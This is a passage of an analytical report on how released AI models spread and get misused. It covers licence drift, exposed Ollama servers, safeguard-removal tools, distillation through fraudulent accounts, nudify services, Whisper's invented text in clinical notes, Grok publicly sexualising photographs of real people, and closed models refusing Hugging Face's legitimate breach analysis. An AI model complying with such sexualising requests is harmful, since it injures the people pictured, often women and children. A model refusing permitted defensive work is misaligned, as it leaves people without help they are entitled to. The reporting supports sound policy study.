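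Restrictions on use can be lost when people modify a model and release the result. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15% of the pairs had different ones. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and Stable Diffusion's licence was among those that people tended to replace. The licence of Google's Gemma models forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different label are most often labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are standard software licences without any such terms.

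A new label doesn't cancel the old licence's terms, but the next person to download the model may see only the new label. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain part of the pattern, since uploaders fill in the label themselves and Apache 2.0 is a common default. The label stayed the same in 85% of pairs, so most people who build directly on a model do learn of its licence, but anyone who wants to ignore it can.

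Derivatives also come with less documentation. Their model cards are on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Someone who downloads a third-generation version may learn very little about what it can do or who has tested it.

Qwen now has the largest family of derivatives. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, and its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones every day. Google's models had 82,506. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Much of the gap between Alibaba's and Hugging Face's figures probably comes from what each company counts as a derivative. Hugging Face's March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes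 every model tagged Qwen.

All of these totals exaggerate the practical effect. By August 2026, Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models, according to The AI Wire. Of these, 85.6% had never reached 200 downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Downloads are also a rough measure. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* explains that any web request for a model's files counts as a download, including requests from automated software, and its analysis ignores derivatives with five downloads or fewer. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. Even on the strictest count, a few thousand derivatives have real audiences, and the original developer cannot know beforehand which ones will.

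Developers also adapt models from other countries. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model, according to a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were adapted from Chinese ones. An American hospital or bank could therefore depend on a choice that a laboratory in Hangzhou made about its training data, without either side knowing.

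### What people do with their copies

A developer normally can't see what happens on other people's computers, but some owners expose their models to the internet by mistake. Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched the internet for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and a stable core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Nearly half of the servers offered models set up to use tools, which let them run code or operate other software.

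According to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, the researchers could read the system prompts (the standing instructions an owner gives a model) for roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity such as fraud, harassment or hacking, and in some cases the production of child sexual abuse material. That is about 2% of all the models they observed.

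The 7.5% can't be generalized to everyone who runs an open-weight model. A prompt that permits something harmful doesn't prove that anybody did it. But the researchers saw only open servers, and people with serious criminal plans have good reason to keep theirs closed. SentinelLABS also found 201 servers with standard prompts that explicitly switch off a model's safety rules, and it regards that count as a minimum.

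The owners can be victims too. A stranger can use an exposed server to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity, and the traffic may appear to come from an ordinary household. A cloud company can disconnect a customer whose server is being abused, but nobody can do the same to a computer in someone's home. The researchers couldn't determine what type of network nearly a fifth of the servers were on.

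Although the servers were scattered, they ran much the same models. Meta's Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the top three families on every measure, and 48% of the servers used the same 4-bit format. A flaw in that format or in one of those families could therefore affect tens of thousands of machines at once. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", because accountability is spread across thousands of homes and offices, nearly all of which depend on the release decisions of a few laboratories. It doesn't conclude that open weights are bad in themselves, and it credits them with allowing research and flexibility that hosted services can't match.

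The creator of one tool for removing models' safeguards claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since the previous year, with over 13 million downloads in total. The claim comes from a Financial Times investigation, as summarised by The Insider, a Russian news site. The average would be about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of the total. He has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers, but his claim about the number of models is believable, because Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 under a common name for this kind of alteration, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

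The author also told the Financial Times that he had removed the restrictions from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google tested how often its published version refuses dangerous requests, but those results don't apply to the modified version, which people could have been using by then. A developer estimating the effect of an open model has to test what it can do without its safeguards, since some users will have that version almost from the first day.

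People also have good reasons to want models that refuse less, as the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face showed. When the company tried to analyze the code that OpenAI's agents had used against it, advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack. Hugging Face instead used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because it ran the model on its own computers, it didn't have to send evidence from the break-in to another company, and Z.ai didn't have to approve or even foresee the use.

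In the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was at least as likely. Opinions on both sides match commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

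The breach supports one of the companies' arguments, that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests. A closed developer could meet some of this need by giving approved security teams a less restricted version, but teams would need approval before an attack began. One successful investigation can't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The answer depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

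### Copying without the file

Someone can distil a model without having its weights by sending it thousands or millions of questions, collecting the answers and fine-tuning another model on them. In the classic form of distillation, the new model (the student) is trained on the probability that the original model (the teacher) assigned to every possible next word, which is more informative than the chosen word alone. Customers of a commercial service usually receive little more than the text, so they need more examples.

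For Alpaca, the Stanford researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and had the OpenAI model generate 52,000 more instructions with answers. Generating these accounted for most of the cost, and training took only three hours on eight rented chips. OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Stanford limited Alpaca to noncommercial research.

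Early evidence suggested that such copies were less capable than they appeared. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained several imitations of ChatGPT. The imitations picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought highly of their answers, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning the models improved little unless their training examples covered the task.

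That finding applied to short chat answers from relatively weak student models. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them long worked solutions from its new R1 model, and the small models became much better at mathematics. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, and it published R1 under a licence that let others distil it too. The experiment suggests that distillation works much better when the answers include the reasoning as well as the result, which is one reason several companies hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

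By 2026 distillation had become a subject of commercial and political dispute. In February Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not stand out for a busy software developer. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

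Outsiders can't check these accusations against the companies' records, and both accusers compete with the companies they accused. Outsiders also can't tell from the number of exchanges how much of a rival's progress came from them, since all three companies employ capable researchers who train their own models. If Anthropic's account is right, though, the episode shows that a developer has limited control even over a closed model. Anthropic could close the accounts, but it couldn't take back the answers, and the models trained on them may not have inherited Claude's refusals.

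Competitors can also reach the same ability without copying anything. Researchers publish their methods, staff move between companies, and the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The Financial Times investigation put the gap at six to twelve months.

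How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the tests. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3, its most powerful open model, is behind the leading closed models overall, but reports better results than some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The lag may also look shorter than it is on well-known tests, because developers can prepare their models for those tests in ways that don't carry over to ordinary work.

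A short lag reduces the benefit of keeping a model closed but doesn't eliminate it. During those months, software makers can repair weaknesses that the closed model has found, and the developer can cut off people who misuse it. If Epoch AI's estimate applies to a particular dangerous ability, a company that finds that ability in a closed model in January should expect outsiders to have a comparable model on their own computers by about May, and no one will be able to withdraw it.

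## Use for purposes the developers did not intend

People can repurpose a system, or use it for a purpose its developers did not intend, without leaking or modifying it. In *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) imagine a free model that analyses how people move, which its makers publish to help prevent accidents at work. The makers later learn that somebody is using it for mass surveillance by analysing how people walk. Gagnon and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to list every forbidden use in a licence on the day of release, partly because ideas about what is acceptable change.

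That is true of some uses, but others are easy to predict. It is also useful to separate three kinds of repurposing, because they leave the developer with different amounts of control:

- A research method becomes a consumer tool. The researchers have published the method, so they can't stop anyone from building on it. Sexual deepfakes began this way.
- People use a general product against its maker's advice, as hospitals did with Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. The maker can warn them, and can sometimes refuse to serve them.
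- A harmful use of a feature becomes its main use while the developer is still running it. This happened to the image editing in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which could have switched the feature off at any time.

### From face swaps to "nudify" services

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. He told Vice that he had used open source software and pictures he found online.

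The method relied on an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. To swap two faces, the user trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each person. Because the encoder is shared, its numbers come to describe what the faces have in common, such as expression and angle, while each decoder learns what one person looks like. The user then feeds the encoder a frame of the performer and passes the result to the actress's decoder, which draws the actress with the performer's expression. Researchers had used autoencoders for years to compress data and clean up noisy images.

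In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, which let people who couldn't program make deepfakes. Reddit banned the deepfakes forum a few weeks later, when it had about 90,000 subscribers, but the software stayed available elsewhere. The technique needed hundreds of pictures of the target, which helps explain why the early victims were famous. Deeptrace, a company that tracked such videos, counted 14,678 deepfakes online in 2019. It classed 96% as non-consensual pornography. Everyone targeted in those videos was a woman, and nearly all were entertainers.

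DeepNude, a program released in June 2019, could make a fake nude picture of a woman from a single photograph, so any woman with a photograph online could become a target. Its anonymous author, who called himself Alberto, built it on pix2pix, a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published with its code. Pix2pix learns from pairs of pictures how to turn one kind into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. Alberto told Vice that he had trained his program on more than 10,000 pictures of naked women. It generated a body to fit the pose in the photograph and needed no information about the woman's real body.

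Alberto withdrew the program a day after Vice wrote about it. He said he had expected a few sales a month and had never thought it would go viral. He wrote that if 500,000 people used it, the probability of misuse would be too high, even though the program watermarked its pictures.

Few developers have said so plainly that their program's impact was bigger than they expected. But Alberto was surprised only by the number of users. The program's single function was to undress women in photographs, and he can't have supposed that most of those women would have agreed to it. He had also told Vice that somebody else would make such a program within a year if he didn't, which is the kind of excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe warn developers against. The case is still Type 2 (bigger than expected) in Critch and Russell's scheme, but that classification doesn't reduce his responsibility.

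DeepNude's creator predicted that copies of the program would circulate, and within two weeks GitHub was removing rebuilt versions. Deeptrace reported that the makers sold DeepNude to an anonymous buyer in July 2019 for $30,000. A year later Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, found a network on the messaging app Telegram where users could send a photograph to a bot and get back a fake nude. The bot was apparently based on DeepNude. By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared fake nudes of at least 104,852 women. Sensity estimated that 70% of the targets were private individuals.

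The Berkeley researchers are in a different position from Alberto, because it is reasonable to call the use unforeseen in their case. A method that turns any kind of picture into any other has no obvious list of uses, and they published it about a year before the first Reddit videos. Researchers who published methods for editing faces or bodies after 2017 already had those videos as a well-known example. Sometimes the researchers themselves are the first to notice a dangerous use. In 2022 a drug-discovery team showed that its model could be used to design toxic compounds, and reported the danger without releasing the model or its output.

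The same methods have also had good uses that nobody planned. The makers of *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary about the persecution of gay people, covered the faces of people in hiding with those of volunteers. Viewers could see the subjects' expressions without learning who they were.

DeepNude's successors are websites and apps called "nudify" services, many of which run on modified versions of Stable Diffusion. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 such providers in September 2023. In July 2025 Wired reported an analysis of 85 nudify sites by the publication Indicator, which found that they had averaged a combined 18.5 million visitors a month over six months and estimated that they might be earning up to $36 million a year. The two figures can't show whether the business grew or shrank, because they cover different lists of sites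 and the lists miss many apps and Telegram bots. Not every visit produces a picture, but both counts are dozens of times higher than the 500,000 users Alberto had thought were too many.

The services openly advertise that they work on people the customer knows. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post asking whether readers had ever wanted to "see your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes". *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied the message board 4chan, where some users post photographs and others fulfil requests to undress the people in them. It also found that the targets now extend well beyond celebrities. According to the study, earlier research overlooked this shift because ordinary victims are scattered, pictures of them don't spread far, and they get little public attention.

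Surveys can reach victims whose pictures never became public. Thorn, an American child protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that about one teenager in 17 had been the target of a fake nude. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated, from surveys in 11 countries, that pictures of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Both figures could be too low, because children may not know that a picture exists or may not want to mention it. The figures also depend on young people being able to distinguish fakes made with AI from those made in other ways.

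The combined harm from these services plausibly reaches a societal scale, but no single developer caused it. It required the published methods, the people who packaged them, the companies that hosted and advertised the services, and the customers. The whole chain is therefore closer to Critch and Russell's Type 1 (diffusion of responsibility), even though DeepNude on its own is Type 2.

### Whisper in the clinic

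OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in September 2022. Anyone could download the weights under the permissive MIT licence. But in the model card, OpenAI recommended against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where mistakes in a transcript could have serious results. It also acknowledged that the model sometimes produced text that nobody had spoken.

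The card also offered an explanation. Whisper chooses each piece of a transcript from both the sound and the text it has already written. The earlier text helps when a word is mumbled, because it narrows down what the word could be. But when the speaker pauses, there is little sound to go on, and the model may continue with whatever text is likely to come next. An invented sentence is fluent and may look plausible, so it can be harder to spot than an ordinary transcription error, which replaces a word with a similar-sounding one.

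In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems had started using a tool based on Whisper. The French company Nabla had fine-tuned the model on medical language and built it into a service that records consultations and drafts doctors' notes. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

The best measurement of the problem is in *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 paper by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. They ran Whisper on about 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. The researchers judged 38% of these additions harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people or falsely appeared to come from an authority. In one recording, a speaker described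 a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The additions were somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia, who pause more.

A rate of 1% per recording could mean a much higher rate per visit. If a consultation is as long as 40 of these recordings, and each stretch independently has a 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of this happening at least once in the visit is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The true figure for Nabla's tool could be far lower, because Nabla had fine-tuned the model, a second program condensed the transcript into notes and might leave the invented text out, and doctors were supposed to check the result. It could also be higher for patients who speak slowly or with difficulty.

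Nabla told the AP that its tool erased the original audio for data safety. Deleting the recordings does protect patients if someone breaks into the system, but it also removed the best evidence of how often the tool was wrong, so outsiders couldn't easily find out. A doctor who doubted a sentence in the notes could check it only against memory.

Use of AI note-takers has kept growing. When Nabla raised $70 million in June 2025, it claimed to serve 85,000 clinicians in more than 130 organisations, nearly three times as many clinicians as the AP had reported eight months earlier. OpenAI introduced newer transcription models in March 2025 and reported that they made fewer errors than Whisper, but products that still run Whisper do not benefit from the improvement.

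Evidence of the benefits has also improved. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA Health to Nabla, a Microsoft product or no AI note-taker. Nabla's users spent nearly 10% less time on each note than the physicians without a tool. The physicians also reported that both products occasionally made clinically significant mistakes. Less paperwork for tens of thousands of doctors is a considerable benefit, but OpenAI did not plan for Whisper to produce either this benefit or the errors.

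Two years before the AP's report, OpenAI had described both the fault and the kind of setting where it would matter. But the warning wasn't binding, because the licence allowed what the model card advised against. Doctors make later decisions from consultation notes, so a false sentence about a drug or an allergy can cause harm months afterwards. Nabla could still reasonably have read the card's advice about "decision-making" as not covering the writing of those notes.

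Nabla also expected the scale, because it planned to sell the tool to as many hospitals as possible. Whisper's use in medicine is therefore a poor example of an unexpectedly large impact, except perhaps from OpenAI's point of view. The public evidence shows that Whisper invents text, but not how many patients false notes have harmed.

### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok has an account on X, the social media platform owned by the same company. Users can mention the account in a reply to someone's photograph and ask it to change the picture. In December 2025, Grok posted the results publicly in the same thread. X also launched one-click picture editing on 29 December. A very large number of users asked Grok to undress women, though many of the requested edits had nothing to do with sex.

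In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of the replies, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for a picture. Bouchaud also analysed 20,000 pictures Grok made for about 8,500 users in the same week, and found that 53% showed people in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing. Only 6% of the pictures showed public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

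Grok's public replies on X made the misuse easy to imitate. A nudify site delivers its picture privately to one customer, but anyone who opened a thread on X could see both the request and the picture. They could then repeat the request under another photograph or reword it to go further. Bouchaud describes a thread in which a teenage girl had posted a picture of herself and several users, one after another, asked Grok to degrade or sexualise her. Grok complied each time. The thread doesn't prove that the users copied one another, but each later user could see that the previous request had worked and that nobody had stopped it.

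On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in the nine days from then until 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Musk's post, the new editing feature, news coverage and imitation all happened within a few days, so the totals don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

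### Counting the pictures

Early counts were far too low. On 31 December the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised picture a minute in the stream it was watching, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation, later estimated about 190 sexualised pictures a minute over the whole episode.

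CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified the sample with automated tools and checked cases by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised pictures in the sample, or 65%, which implies just over 3 million in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children, or 0.5%, which implies about 23,000 in total.

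Random sampling adds little uncertainty to the larger number. With 20,000 pictures, the margin of error on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 pictures either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases, so it is less precise, with a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging who looks like a child adds some uncertainty in both directions.

CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters much more. It counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of a man who asked to see himself in swimming trunks would count. CCDH also didn't assess whether the people in the pictures had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. So the number of non-consensual pictures is smaller than the estimated 3 million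 sexualised ones by an unknown amount. Bouchaud found that people nearly always called on Grok under someone else's post, which suggests that the difference isn't large.

Conger and colleagues used a stricter method. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the pictures, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection themselves. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million pictures, most likely showed sexualised women. Even this lower figure is about 40 times the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held at its peak in 2023, although a video takes more work to make than a picture.

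### What xAI knew and what it changed

X limited picture-making through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the time zone. Accounts with paid verification had made 22% of the pictures before the change, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), so the limit excluded most of the people who had been using the feature. By 13 and 14 January, the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%, which suggests that X had also added technical safeguards. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users.

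The new rules covered the account on X but not Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics, where Bouchaud works, found people using those to make far more explicit pictures and videos. In October 2026 the company, by then SpaceXAI, added restrictions on pornographic content there for UK users, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. The same report notes that Reuters had found Grok still sexualising pictures of people even when users said the people pictured hadn't consented.

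xAI can't convincingly claim that this use was unforeseen. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in public replies on X, in an article that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such pictures, lists among its sources. In August xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Reuters that it had warned that month of a nudification tool "waiting to be weaponized". AI Forensics adds that users didn't have to trick Grok into anything, since plain requests worked. It concludes that the provider can't plead a lack of foreseeability.

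The company prepared little for a service of this size. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put its users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year. European law requires X to assess the risks of its platform every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

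It is harder to say whether xAI expected the scale. Complaints about Grok in the summer concerned far fewer pictures, and a company might honestly fail to predict a fourteenfold rise in nine days. That could excuse the first days at most. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, so he knew what was happening, yet X took five more days to limit the feature. On 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the platform's history, without mentioning the pictures. Most of this episode therefore looks like Type 4 (wilful indifference) rather than Type 2.

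French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy over the pictures to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 report in Le Monde that Vergnolle links to. If they could prove that, the pictures would have been intended, but so far this is only a suspicion. X has maintained that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

### How regulators responded

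Governments acted quickly at first. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, began investigating X the same day, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

Formal decisions have taken much longer. On 14 October Ofcom announced that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties. If it believes X failed, it must first issue a provisional view and give X a chance to respond. The European Commission's investigation was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle's article appeared. X limited the feature in less than a week once it chose to, so early pressure from governments and the public probably did more to reduce the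 number of pictures than any fine could.

The EU has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate pictures or child sexual abuse material, through a change to the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making such material, such as abuse detection. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

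Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had yet to enforce the existing ones against X. But the ban covers Grok's separate app and website, which fall outside the platform law that the Commission is using against X. It should work best against companies with a known address and revenue to lose. Small nudify services can ignore a regulator more easily, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect.

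## Unexpected popularity and why it is hard to forecast

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had a million users five days after launch, though most of the employees who had guessed the number had expected tens of thousands. Nobody had leaked or altered it. OpenAI wanted the public to try it but underestimated how many people would.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI started building ChatGPT in early 2022, mainly to improve its language models, since conversations produce constant feedback on a model's answers. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that early testers were lukewarm because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert assistants for particular professions, but it lacked the right data and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort.

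Many OpenAI employees still doubted that ChatGPT was worth releasing. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, that August, and people used to it were no longer impressed by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. A colleague of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, recalled on OpenAI's podcast (2025) that Sutskever asked ChatGPT ten hard questions on the eve of the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Sam Altman, the chief executive, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he made the final decision to go ahead. But researchers who spoke to The Verge for *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) said that John Schulman, a co-founder, cast the deciding vote and that Altman also favored the release.

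The team then had ChatGPT ready in about ten days. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, says on Lenny's Podcast (*Nick Turley*) that they planned to look at the data after the holidays and wind the service down. OpenAI presented it on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". Altman announced it on Twitter as an early demo with many limitations (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Accounts of what the staff expected differ. The Verge describes an internal poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues called one guess of a million wildly optimistic. An article in The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, describes a betting pool on the first week in which the highest guess was 100,000. There may have been two polls, or people may have remembered one poll differently. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of the company, adds that the engineers set up enough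 server capacity for 100,000 users, to be safe. The server capacity is the strongest evidence of the three, because the engineers spent money on it and meant it to exceed the demand they expected.

Users in Japan crashed the ChatGPT site within hours, while OpenAI's researchers were asleep. Turley remembers thinking on the first day that the dashboard must be broken, on the second that this might be a local craze in Japan, on the third that ChatGPT was going viral but would die off, and on the fourth that it was going to change the world. Altman was slower to believe it, and Andrew Mayne, the host of OpenAI's podcast, recalls him telling the staff at the Christmas party that interest would fade. Meanwhile, the company had run out of chips and database connections, and many visitors saw a page with a poem about being out of order.

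Even after the launch, outsiders could hardly tell how popular ChatGPT was. The figure of 100 million users within two months comes from outside estimates. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* cites one of them, a count of website visitors by the analytics firm Similarweb. The Verge gives more than 30 million users for the same date, and Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* estimated just over 5 million in early 2023. These sources didn't all count the same thing, since many people visit a website once and never return, but a twentyfold spread is still large for a product so widely discussed.

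OpenAI later published its own counts of weekly ChatGPT users, which IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects. The number was 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. It passed a billion at the end of August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion, about one person in seven worldwide, in September or October.

OpenAI had prepared ChatGPT's safeguards for a much smaller audience. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (Heaven, 2023), Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the team didn't think of ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same kinds of unwanted output. That was a fair judgement about each answer, but it didn't account for how many answers ChatGPT would give. Agarwal said that problems the team already knew about,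 such as bias and refusals that users could get around, became critical because ChatGPT was so popular. Many schools banned it over cheating, and spammers and scammers began using it. Other people used it to debug code or write emails they had been dreading.

### Why a familiar model spread so quickly

ChatGPT was not much more capable than models OpenAI already offered. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said standard tests showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and those earlier models. Any software company could have built something similar on the API, and Turley thinks such a product would have become popular too.

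One explanation is that ChatGPT was free. Rachitsky, in *Inside ChatGPT*, also counts the lack of a waiting list among the accidental decisions that turned out to matter. People could try ChatGPT as soon as they heard about it, while they were still curious. Many of them would not have tried it if they had had to pay or wait two weeks. According to Turley, OpenAI first introduced a paid subscription to turn away less serious users when the servers couldn't cope, which supports this explanation.

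The chat format also made the model easier to use. Earlier models often needed carefully worded instructions, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained partly on conversations, was better at working out what a user meant. If the first answer was wrong, the user could say so. Altman had noticed that developers were already chatting with the older models on a page meant for testing them, which in hindsight was one of the better clues that a chat product would be popular.

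Schulman's Twitter feed filled up with screenshots of conversations in the days after the launch. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an early review, mentions users showing off jokes, raps, poems and a letter from Santa Claus. A screenshot shows both the request and the answer, so it advertises the product and teaches the viewer how to use it.

All of these explanations came after the fact, and similar products had failed. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no interest. Meta put Galactica, a model for scientific writing, on a free public website in the same month that ChatGPT launched, and took it down within days because it made up research. People also shared plenty of screenshots of Galactica, but many showed its mistakes. ChatGPT was also lucky in its timing, because it launched during NeurIPS, the largest AI conference,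 and quickly became the main topic of conversation there. When Leike was asked a few months later why ChatGPT had spread, he said that OpenAI didn't know.

### How imitation drives growth

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published what became the standard model of how new products spread:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

- N is the number of people who have adopted the product by time t, and dN/dt is the rate at which new people adopt it.
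- M is the size of the market, meaning everyone who will ever adopt the product.
- p is the rate at which people who haven't adopted it do so independently, for example after seeing an advertisement.
- q is the strength of imitation. The formula multiplies it by N/M, the share of the market that has already adopted, so imitation has more effect as more people join.

Each of the M − N people who have yet to adopt does so at the rate p + qN/M. A 1990 review by Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann found average values of about 0.03 per year for p and 0.38 per year for q. With those values, 3% of the remaining market adopts per year at the start. When half the market has the product, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22%. Over the product's life, imitation accounts for about four in five adoptions.

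Multiplying out the brackets shows why early sales are such a poor guide to the final total:

dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − qN²/M

The first term is a steady flow of people who adopt on their own. The second makes growth exponential if q is larger than p, because every new user adds to the rate. The third eventually stops the growth as the market fills up, but it is tiny while N is small compared with M. Early data can therefore be used to estimate the steady flow and the speed of growth, but they contain almost no information about M.

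Suppose two products each attract 1,000 people a day at first, independently of existing users, and both have an imitation rate q of 0.3 per day. One has a potential market of a million people and the other 100 million.

| Day | Users, market of 1 million | Users, market of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,000 | 64,000 |
| 20 | 577,000 | 1.3 million |
| 30 | 965,000 | 21 million |

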